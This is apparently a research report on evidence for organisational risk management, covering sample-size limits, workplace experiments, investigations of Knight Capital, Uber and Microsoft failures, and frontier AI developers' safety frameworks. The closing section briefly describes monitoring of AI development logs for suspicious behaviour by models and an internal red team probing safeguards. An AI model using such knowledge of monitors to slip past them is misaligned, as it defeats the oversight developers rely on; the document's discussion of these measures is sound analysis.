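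n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The study would need about 1,140 firm-years of data from firms with the better governance and 1,140 from firms without it. The first group would have about 23 serious incidents and the second about 46. With six firms in each group, collecting that much data would take about 190 years. In roughly seven years out of ten, none of the twelve firms would have a serious incident.

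Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats every firm-year as independent. A firm with poor security this year will probably have poor security next year, so ten years of data from one firm contain less information than one year from each of ten similar firms. The firms and their products would also change greatly well before the study ended.

A large sample does not help much if few firms in it have the feature researchers want to study. Haislip and colleagues had 9,633 firm-years, but firms had a technology committee in only 230 of them. At the sample's average breach rate, those 230 would include about three breaches.

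More data would not remove the detection problem either. Suppose better governance halves the rate of serious incidents, from 4% of firm-years to 2%, but also doubles the share that becomes public, from half to all. Firms with better governance and firms without it would then both have public incidents in 2% of firm-years, and a study of public incidents would find no difference between them even with a million firm-years of data.

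Researchers can make the task easier by studying more common events, such as near misses. If better governance cut the share of firms with a near miss from 40% to 20% a year, a study would need only about 80 firm-years in each group, or 13 years with six firms per group. A single company can provide even more observations. The medicines company, for example, can check thousands of the assistant's answers in a week. But a near miss injures no patient who could complain, so it usually comes to light only if an employee reports it. A firm that punished people for reporting near misses could therefore appear to be improving faster than one that encouraged reporting.

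## What experiments find

Firms that manage risk well usually differ in other ways from firms that manage it badly, so comparing them leaves doubt about whether risk management explains their results. Experiments remove most of this doubt. Researchers choose at random who gets a new rule or training course and who carries on as before, so only the treatment or luck can explain a later difference between the groups. Few researchers have done this inside technology companies, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed. The most useful experiments come from other workplaces, including a phone factory and a hospital system, and each tests a small part of risk management.

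### Talking about risks before the work starts

Earlier evidence that discussing risks helps projects came from people judging their own work. In 2014, de Bakker and colleagues also used an objective measure of success, in an experiment on 53 project groups that tested the effect of a single activity, risk identification. Identifying risks improved the groups' results both on that measure and in people's own opinion. Communication between members while they identified the risks played a crucial part. In the summary of the doctoral thesis behind this research, de Bakker reports that the groups that discussed the risks produced higher-quality results.

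This is some of the best evidence for holding a risk meeting instead of sending out a form, but the size of the benefit is less certain. If researchers split 53 groups evenly between two conditions, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large. Experiments this small often miss modest effects and overestimate the ones they detect.

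### Managers who ask what their staff need

A risk meeting achieves little if people are afraid to speak. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) tested whether managers could reduce this fear at a global healthcare company, using data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees. The company emailed some managers to encourage regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, one group of managers asked employees what was important to them and where they needed support. A second group focused on getting tasks done. The company told managers in the control group only that it was studying meeting habits.

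Meetings about employees' needs increased psychological safety, but meetings about tasks did so only where it was already moderate. The meetings also improved employees' ratings of their leaders and of their team's innovativeness. They were particularly effective for junior leaders and majority-male teams.

Emailing managers takes little effort, so it is encouraging that it had any effect. However, the trial did not test whether employees who feel safe will report a danger. An engineer who is comfortable suggesting a new feature may still be afraid to say that Monday's launch should wait. Castro and colleagues registered the trial's aims in October 2021, which made it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. But the sample changed between versions of the paper. In November 2022 they described a trial with more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, about twice as many teams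 as in the 2025 revision.

### Workers who hid their best methods

Many advocates of transparency assume that managers who can see more of the work will understand it better. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) examined this assumption at a factory in southern China, then the world's second-largest mobile phone plant. Managers could see clearly across floors as long as football fields, and the colour of a worker's hat showed their job and rank.

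Bernstein first placed three students on the assembly lines for a month, disguised as ordinary workers. Their colleagues taught them faster ways of doing the job and told them to stop using these whenever a manager or customer approached. One student estimated that a shortcut for applying barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. Some lines also had extra people at busy stations, who were sent to a rest area when an important visitor was due. The open floor and coloured hats made all this easier because workers could see managers coming.

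Output fell when managers were watching. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained little from working faster, but they wanted to meet their targets without complaints from managers. They thought that explaining a better method would take time and might get them into trouble, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. Even the public figures were unreliable. Each line had a whiteboard for its hourly output, and one student noticed that the person filling it in always wrote 240 without checking the computer.

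Bernstein had planned an experiment that would make the work more visible. Then engineers hung a curtain between two lines, and a worker said they would be much more productive with curtains all the way round, so Bernstein tested that instead. Of 16 lines, which by then were making USB data cards, two chosen at random worked behind curtains for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the study compared four curtained line-shifts with 28 others.

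| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained line-shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other line-shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

Output on the curtained lines therefore rose by 24.9 units an hour relative to the others, or about 12% of its starting level. Other calculations give increases as low as 14.5 units. The most cautious calculation, which uses only one average before and one average after the curtains went up for each line-shift, gives 21.2 units, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.5 to 40. Because only two physical lines had curtains, the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. Bernstein also could not remove the curtains to see whether output fell again, because the busy season had begun and the factory later reorganised the lines.

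Workers said they had used their privacy in three ways, which contributed about equally: fixing small problems as they arose, trying out new methods, and avoiding interruptions. On one line, staff copied down English error messages they could not read and had an engineering manager translate them, so they could fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer.

### What managers should be able to see

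The curtain hid only what individual workers were doing from minute to minute, so the experiment does not support secrecy about results. Managers still received each line's output and quality figures from the computer system. Engineers came as usual when a line stopped, and the line leader expected to open the curtain for serious problems. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and people went inside to find out what had changed. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's later review of management research, found that organisations increasingly watch the details of individual activity rather than results.

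The medicines company could apply this by letting its engineers experiment with test questions and argue about drafts in private, while automatically recording the results of the agreed dose test in a log that the risk function can read. If the head of risk read every draft, engineers might move their frank discussions to private messages, and the official record could look tidy but leave those discussions out.

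This is compatible with the case for open reporting, which depends on employees choosing to pass information on rather than on managers looking for it. Managers at the factory observed workers a great deal, but workers reported very little to them. Senior managers wanted ideas for improvement and were surprised to learn how many the workers had. One experienced employee said that workers knew what worked well but did not have "the kind of data" that others wanted as proof. Giving workers a safe way to test an idea before defending it solved that problem, which more surveillance would not have done.

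The finding is harder to apply where shortcuts can hurt people. A bad shortcut in a phone factory soon shows up as defective units. But some workers also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and counting defect-free units would not reveal a hand injury. An engineer who privately skips a dose test may save time for years before anyone connects the omission to a child's poisoning. Private departures from a rule can also begin the normalisation of deviance. The case for checking the work itself is stronger when harm takes longer to show up in the results.

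Being watched can also encourage behaviour that managers want. Fernández Castro (2025), in *Managing Culture*, reports a trial in 78 branches of a large Ugandan bank. In a randomly chosen half of the branches, the bank publicly honoured the 20% of staff whom colleagues and supervisors rated most helpful. Two months later, the researchers invited employees in all the branches to share advice for struggling colleagues, and randomly varied who would know whether they had taken part. When nobody would know, 44% took part in branches with the award and 43% in the others. When top managers would know, participation was 30% higher in the branches with the award.

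The bank's results probably differ from the factory's because factory workers expected trouble for breaking a rule, while bank employees had just seen their employer reward people for helping. Being watched seems to make people do more of whatever they believe the observer values. If the medicines company promotes the engineers who ship fastest, watching them more closely may only make them appear faster.

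### Near misses that feel like successes

Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident depends on people being reassured by lucky escapes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

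In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of these, according to an online supplement by Dillon and Tinsley, both groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. People with information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily think failure was statistically less likely. Their choice is therefore hard to defend as sensible learning from experience.

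People may apply a written limit less consistently after a near miss. Suppose a pharmacist happens to catch a wrong dose before a parent gives it to a child. The engineers may still believe that the assistant makes dangerous errors 0.15% of the time, yet feel more comfortable about shipping it. The company could counter this by recording every result above the limit as a failure, whether or not a patient was harmed.

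Dillon and Tinsley suggest that organisations lose a chance to learn when they do not hold managers accountable for near misses. Punishing managers would encourage them to hide the next near miss, so a firm would do better to examine whether the decision was reasonable given what the manager knew, and to protect whoever reported the problem.

The way a firm describes a near miss may also matter. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) summarises later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in which people who interpreted near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk. An incident report that begins "no patients were harmed" invites this interpretation, while "a child nearly received an adult dose" describes the same event without the reassurance.

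These experiments isolate one step in a process that took years at NASA. Participants faced no consequences for a wrong choice, and real managers with a launch at stake may be more careful, or more eager to be reassured. Because some participants were NASA staff, the tendency to rate near misses as successes is less likely to be limited to inexperienced students.

### Training that staff click away

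A company can apply a policy consistently and still gain little from it. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a training page to anyone who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial of this method, with one round of emails a month, among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation.

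The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page if they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message. On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. After adjustment for the type of email and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%).

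The wording of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, and an attacker may need only one employee to click.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received interactive training without completing any. But employees chose whether to finish, so careful people may have been both more likely to complete the training and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked, but they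 had not assigned the course dates at random either.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* lists a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues on 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than further training in rules did. By contrast, Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees in which those who received embedded training did worse than those who received none. Some training may therefore work, but a completion certificate is poor evidence that the training worked.

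In an average month at UC San Diego Health, about 84% of employees were up to date with the annual course. That rate would look good in a compliance report, and it is success at the second level. It is also an example of means–ends decoupling, which the researchers could detect because they had a control group. If the organisation had instead trained everyone and gradually sent less convincing emails, clicks would have fallen and the training would have appeared to work.

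### How to test a costly commitment

No experiment described here assigned executive commitment across whole firms. A board is unlikely to let researchers decide at random whether its chief executive gives the risk team real authority. Even if it did, employees might soon realise that the chief executive was following instructions rather than acting out of commitment. The firms that volunteered would probably have unusually committed leaders already, and there would be too few of them to detect a change in rare accidents.

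The bank's award comes closest to testing executive commitment, since top management helped to introduce it and it changed the behaviour of employees who did not win. But praising helpful staff requires little sacrifice from a bank, so a better test is whether leaders accept a late launch.

Researchers could test this inside one large company by introducing a review rule in stages. The rule might require an independent reviewer to approve an update's test results before launch, and let only a named executive overrule the reviewer, in writing. If the company had 30 product teams, each launching about ten updates a year, the researchers would randomly divide the teams into three groups of ten.

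| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old rule | New rule | New rule | New rule |
| B | Old rule | Old rule | New rule | New rule |
| C | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | New rule |

Every team would get the new rule within a year, which is easier to justify to managers than leaving half the teams out. In months 4–6 the researchers would compare the change in group A with the change in groups B and C. If a better testing tool had improved all the teams, that improvement would cancel out. Bernstein used the same kind of comparison to test the curtains.

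The outcome should not depend on what the teams choose to report. To keep detection the same for every team, separate testers could test each update with the same hidden questions, without knowing which rule applied, and record whether its error rate exceeded the company's limit. The researchers would also record which launches the review delayed or changed, and how often an executive overruled the reviewer.

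A trial of this size could produce a useful answer. The 30 teams would launch about 300 updates in the year, or about 10 each, with half of the total under each rule. As with near misses, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of updates above the limit would take about 80 independent updates under each rule. But if updates from the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 150 under each rule, which is about as many as the teams would launch. This estimate is rough, because comparing each team with itself reduces the number needed, while allowing for changes over time increases it.

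Some teams might rush out updates before their start date, so the company should announce each date only shortly beforehand. Engineers who moved between teams could take the new habits with them, which would make the rule look less effective than it was. Throughout the trial, the company would have to keep its existing safety tests and stop any dangerous launch, whichever group the team was in. UC San Diego Health set a useful precedent by building its trial into a programme it already ran and assuring employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

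To test executives' behaviour more directly, the researchers could make a second random choice, requiring the executive to attend the review for half of the teams and explain the decision to the engineers in person. If those teams shipped fewer updates above the limit than the others, the executive's visible involvement would have had an effect beyond that of the written rule. The result might still depend on the company having unusually willing leaders, so other firms would need to repeat the trial. Fernández Castro's team repeated its award trial at a second bank, where willingness to help rose by 13%, but with only 30 branches the increase could have been due to chance.

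## What investigations of failures at technology companies find

Researchers cannot experiment with disasters, but after one happens, government investigators can often obtain logs, video and testimony that firms seldom show outsiders. Three American investigations reconstruct the decisions behind a brokerage firm's loss of $460 million in 45 minutes, the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car, and the theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers.

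### Knight Capital: new code on seven servers out of eight

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, traced the firm's failure back nine years in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's original order.
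2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. To switch it on, they reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, whose code they meant to delete.
4. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight required no second technician to check, and this system had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight had them.
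5. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
6. The eighth server then ran the old code. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent out millions of orders without ever registering that it had bought or sold enough. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not trigger an automatic stop, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

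Knight lacked consistency, because some of its groups had written rules for installing code and others did not. Internal transparency also failed, because the warning reached people's inboxes but nobody had the job of reading it.

There is less evidence about executive commitment. An SEC rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls complied with the rule, but Knight's 2012 certificate did not include this statement. This suggests Knight treated the review as a formality, but it does not show what the chief executive knew or had refused to pay for.

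Knight settled "without admitting or denying" the findings, so they were not tested at a hearing. It paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, and the risk of that much larger loss had not been enough to make Knight check its code properly.

### Uber: safeguards that depended on one another

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone.

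The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as its engineers had intended.

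An experimental system will make mistakes like this, so the people around it need other safeguards. Uber had weakened four of them.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | Uber's reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | Its radar could interfere with Uber's | On, with Uber's radars at a different frequency |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed for a second, and not used at full strength merely to soften a crash | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | No delay, and used to soften a crash |
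| Second operator | Removed in autumn 2017 | To run more test cars, after a tablet had made note-taking easier | Restored |
| Camera facing the operator | Managers rarely checked the video | None given | Automatic alerts to the operator and supervisor |

Each decision had some logic, but together they left the car dependent on one person staying alert. The engineers who delayed the braking relied on the operator to step in. Managers then removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator was distracted, and they seldom checked the video that would have shown it.

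Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The unit had no separate second line, as the three lines model uses the term, to assess the combined effect of the four decisions.

The NTSB also found that Uber enforced its rules unevenly. Using a phone while operating a car was supposed to lead to dismissal, but of the 18 operators whom managers identified as breaking the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, nine were fired and nine were retrained. Managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a problem, so other operators had probably broken the policy too. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the previous quarter.

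Uber's decision to remove the second operator is the best evidence about executive commitment, because the company told investigators that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two operators.

Disclosure to outsiders was largely voluntary. The federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments, and Uber published one more than seven months after the crash. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California.

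The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing failures. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials confirmed that they had disabled Volvo's braking and acknowledged that they had underestimated how hard the operators' job was.

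Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It set up an independent safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. Engineers at Uber and Volvo found that they could solve the radar problem. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that Uber had fixed that particular fault, although its engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

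It is much harder to tell whether Uber had become safer in general. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Before the crash, its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so even a badly managed programme could go a long time without killing anyone.

### Microsoft: a key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the emails of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry specialists, to investigate. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

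The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to sign tokens, which show that someone has logged in, so anyone who steals a key can forge tokens. Companies limit this danger by rotating their keys, which means regularly replacing them and cancelling the old ones.

Microsoft had automated key rotation for business accounts but still rotated consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys. It had no system for alerting staff to the age of active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. A separate software flaw let a consumer key open business email as well.

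The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert its analysts had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. At Knight, by contrast, nobody was responsible for following up the 97 emails.

The State Department could set up the alert only because it paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. The Commerce Department had no such licence and could not examine what the hackers had done earlier. Microsoft has since stopped charging extra for detailed logs of this kind.

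The board's strongest evidence about external transparency concerns a blog post that Microsoft published in September 2023. The post said that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. Until then, customers thought that Microsoft had found and closed the hole, when it did not know how the hackers had got in.

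Microsoft protected two sets of keys to different standards, which was a failure of consistency. On executive commitment, the board concluded that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It inferred this mainly from what the company did, such as stopping key rotation without prioritizing an automated replacement. It did not publish budgets or minutes showing which executives had weighed the risk of another outage against the risk of a stolen key.

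Microsoft cooperated fully with the board and contested little, though it told the board that the errors in the blog post were "not material", and the board disagreed. In June 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

### What Microsoft changed afterwards

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. The board had already begun its review but did not publish its findings until April 2024, so the published criticism could not have prompted the launch, though it may have influenced what Microsoft did next. In May 2024 Microsoft said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against its security plans.

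Most of the later evidence describes effort. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security for 11 months. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* adds that every employee's performance review now covers security and that 99% of employees had completed mandatory training. If the figure for engineers is accurate, it is substantial evidence of executive commitment, because those engineers could have built products instead. The training figure is much weaker evidence, because a phishing trial at an American hospital system has shown that completed training can achieve very little.

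Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft chose the objectives and judged its own progress, and an objective can reach its target without any fall in the number of intrusions. A count of intrusions would not reliably show whether Microsoft's security had improved either. The number could rise despite an improvement, because attackers now use AI to find weaknesses faster and because better detection could uncover more intrusions.

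Outside opinion is mixed. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported seeing "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. Joyce was a member of the board that had criticised the company, which makes the praise more credible, but it is his impression, not an audit. A sceptic writing in Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that Microsoft halted development of its main software during a security campaign in 2002 but did not do so this time. The board had recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security improved, so a list of features delayed for this reason would be better evidence than another count of objectives.

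The board also wanted the US cybersecurity agency to review the large cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. The board itself would struggle to follow up, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

Outsiders can check one part of the original problem, which is whether Microsoft has stopped rotating its signing keys. Microsoft publishes the public counterparts of these keys so that other software can recognise genuine tokens. Anyone could record how long each public key stays published, and one that remained for years would suggest that rotation had stopped again. This would test only one control, but it would not depend on Microsoft's account of its progress.

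### Records that contradict what people say

In the Uber case, the operator told investigators that the phone had been in a purse and that the car's tablet had been the distraction. Records from the streaming service showed a programme playing throughout the trip, while the tablet's data showed that nobody was using it just before the crash. A researcher who relied on interviews would probably have blamed the tablet and might have recommended redesigning it.

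Investigators can also question a company for months. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned in an interview with Microsoft that the blog post was mistaken, and Microsoft corrected it after the board asked follow-up questions. Until then, a researcher relying on what Microsoft had published would have taken the post as a frank explanation of the theft.

The value of this access depends partly on how much a company risks by being candid. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The SEC, by contrast, was enforcing a rule, and Knight agreed to the published order as part of a settlement. The order is therefore good evidence of which controls were missing, but weaker evidence of why managers had not introduced them.

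### How knowing the outcome affects the verdict

The investigators knew the outcome of each case, which makes the decisions that led to it stand out. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Uber report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The danger was foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. That did not make the crash itself predictable, and after so many trips without a death, the managers who removed the second operator may have thought the risk was small. NASA's managers had similar reassurance before the Challenger launch.

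It is fairer to judge a decision by what the company knew when it made it. Microsoft had good reason to distrust manual key rotation in 2021, because the process had just contributed to a major outage. However, attackers linked to the same group had targeted login systems in 2009 and 2011, and Google, Amazon and Oracle had strengthened theirs in response. Microsoft could have known that leaving old keys active was dangerous, so criticising it for doing so does not depend on hindsight.

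The 97 emails at Knight are harder to judge. How careless it was to ignore them depends on how rare such messages were. If staff received hundreds on an ordinary morning, ignoring them was a predictable result of a badly designed system. In either case, the emails look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30.

The conclusions about culture also risk being circular. The Cyber Safety Review Board cited Microsoft's errors as evidence of an inadequate security culture, and the NTSB treated Uber's failings as the consequence of an inadequate safety culture. A poor culture can explain a company's errors only if there is evidence of it besides the errors themselves.

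Both investigations found some evidence that did not depend on the accident. Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator, before or after the crash. The NTSB found that operator impairment played no part in the crash, so this lapse is a separate sign that Uber did not follow its own rules. Microsoft's slow correction of the blog post likewise could not have caused the intrusion, but it shows how the company treated an inconvenient fact.

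### Companies with the same faults and no accident

Investigators seldom visit companies where nothing has gone wrong, so they cannot tell how many of those companies have the same fault. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 stockbroking firms install new code without a second check, and each year 1% of firms have a disaster, both among those that check and those that don't. There will be about ten disasters a year, about six of them at firms without a second check. Investigators of those six would find that each firm lacked the check and might well recommend it to the whole industry, even though in this example it makes no difference.

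Now suppose the check halves the risk, so that 1% of firms without it have a disaster but only 0.5% of firms with it do. Firms without the check will have about six disasters, and firms with it will have two. Three quarters of the disasters will then involve a missing check, but readers can't tell from that figure whether the check helps unless they also know that 60% of all firms lack one.

A second check could still have helped at Knight. The SEC traced how the missing code led to the loss, and a competent reviewer would probably have noticed that the code was missing. A detailed reconstruction can show that a safeguard would have helped in one case, but not how often it would help elsewhere or whether a firm would prevent more harm by spending the money on something else.

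The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to solving this problem. It interviewed the other large American cloud companies and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked. But it relied on the companies' own accounts of those controls, and it concentrated on the ones that would have helped against this intrusion. A company that rotated its keys properly could still have had a serious weakness that the board had no reason to look for.

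Fortune's comparison of Uber with Cruise has the same limitation. Cruise used two operators, but comparing Uber with one competitor does not show how many other companies tested with a single operator and had no fatal crash. To find out, the NTSB would have to ask every company testing self-driving cars the same questions it asked Uber, including how often managers review the video and who can stop a test. It could then compare their answers with their crashes per mile over the following years. Assessors would judge each company's safety management without knowing which companies would later have an accident.

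## What frontier AI developers' published rules and structures show

Government investigators can obtain a company's logs after a disaster, but anyone judging a frontier AI developer before anything goes wrong has to rely mostly on what it publishes. The main document is its frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies that had published a framework, keeping a promise linked to the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six others, including the French developer Mistral, had made the same promise but published no framework.

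### How a framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer picks a threat, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, which describes how capable a model would have to be to make that threat much more serious. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies safeguards that it should have specified in advance, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should also commit the developer to pausing if its safeguards are not good enough.

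The medicines company's limit of one dangerous answer in a thousand is the same kind of rule, but it was easier to write because the company's engineers can count dangerous answers. A frontier AI developer has to write rules for capabilities that no model has had yet, and some of the possible harms are too severe to learn about by trial and error.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a good example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. One threshold concerns models that automate AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger forward. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases:

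- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company progressing at double the rate would achieve in one year. The baseline is partly hypothetical, since nobody can observe how fast AI would now be improving without AI's help.

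Anthropic's planned response has five parts. The company will complete ambitious research projects on security. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will systematically assess how its models tend to behave, and build an internal red team that finds more ways round its safeguards than outsiders do in its reward programme. It will also publish Risk Reports on all this, with a review by at least one outside expert. Anthropic grades its own progress, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the red-team goal as completed in October 2026, three months early.

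None of the five parts is a pause in development or deployment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing both if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it says it may pause in other circumstances. The policy also lists stricter measures, such as controls that even a malicious chief executive could not get round, but only as recommendations for the whole industry.

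### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the announcement was about the company's research and the document's assessment was about a single model.

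The distinction could affect whether outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning. The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot assess its conclusions. An announcement about future models does not clearly satisfy the first condition. Anthropic can still commission a review voluntarily, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to request one.

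One outside review suggests how much judgement the threshold requires. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any such removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information.

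### Twelve frameworks marked against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and published a reason for each of the 780 marks. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, another marked everything else, and two more checked the results. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones such as "we will".

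Anthropic came first with 34% overall and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores for internal organisation varied widely:

| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment ("tone from the top") | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
| Risk culture | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% | Eight of the twelve at 10% or lower |
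| Central risk function | NVIDIA 50%, Naver 25%, Magic 10% | The other nine at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | The other eight at 0% |
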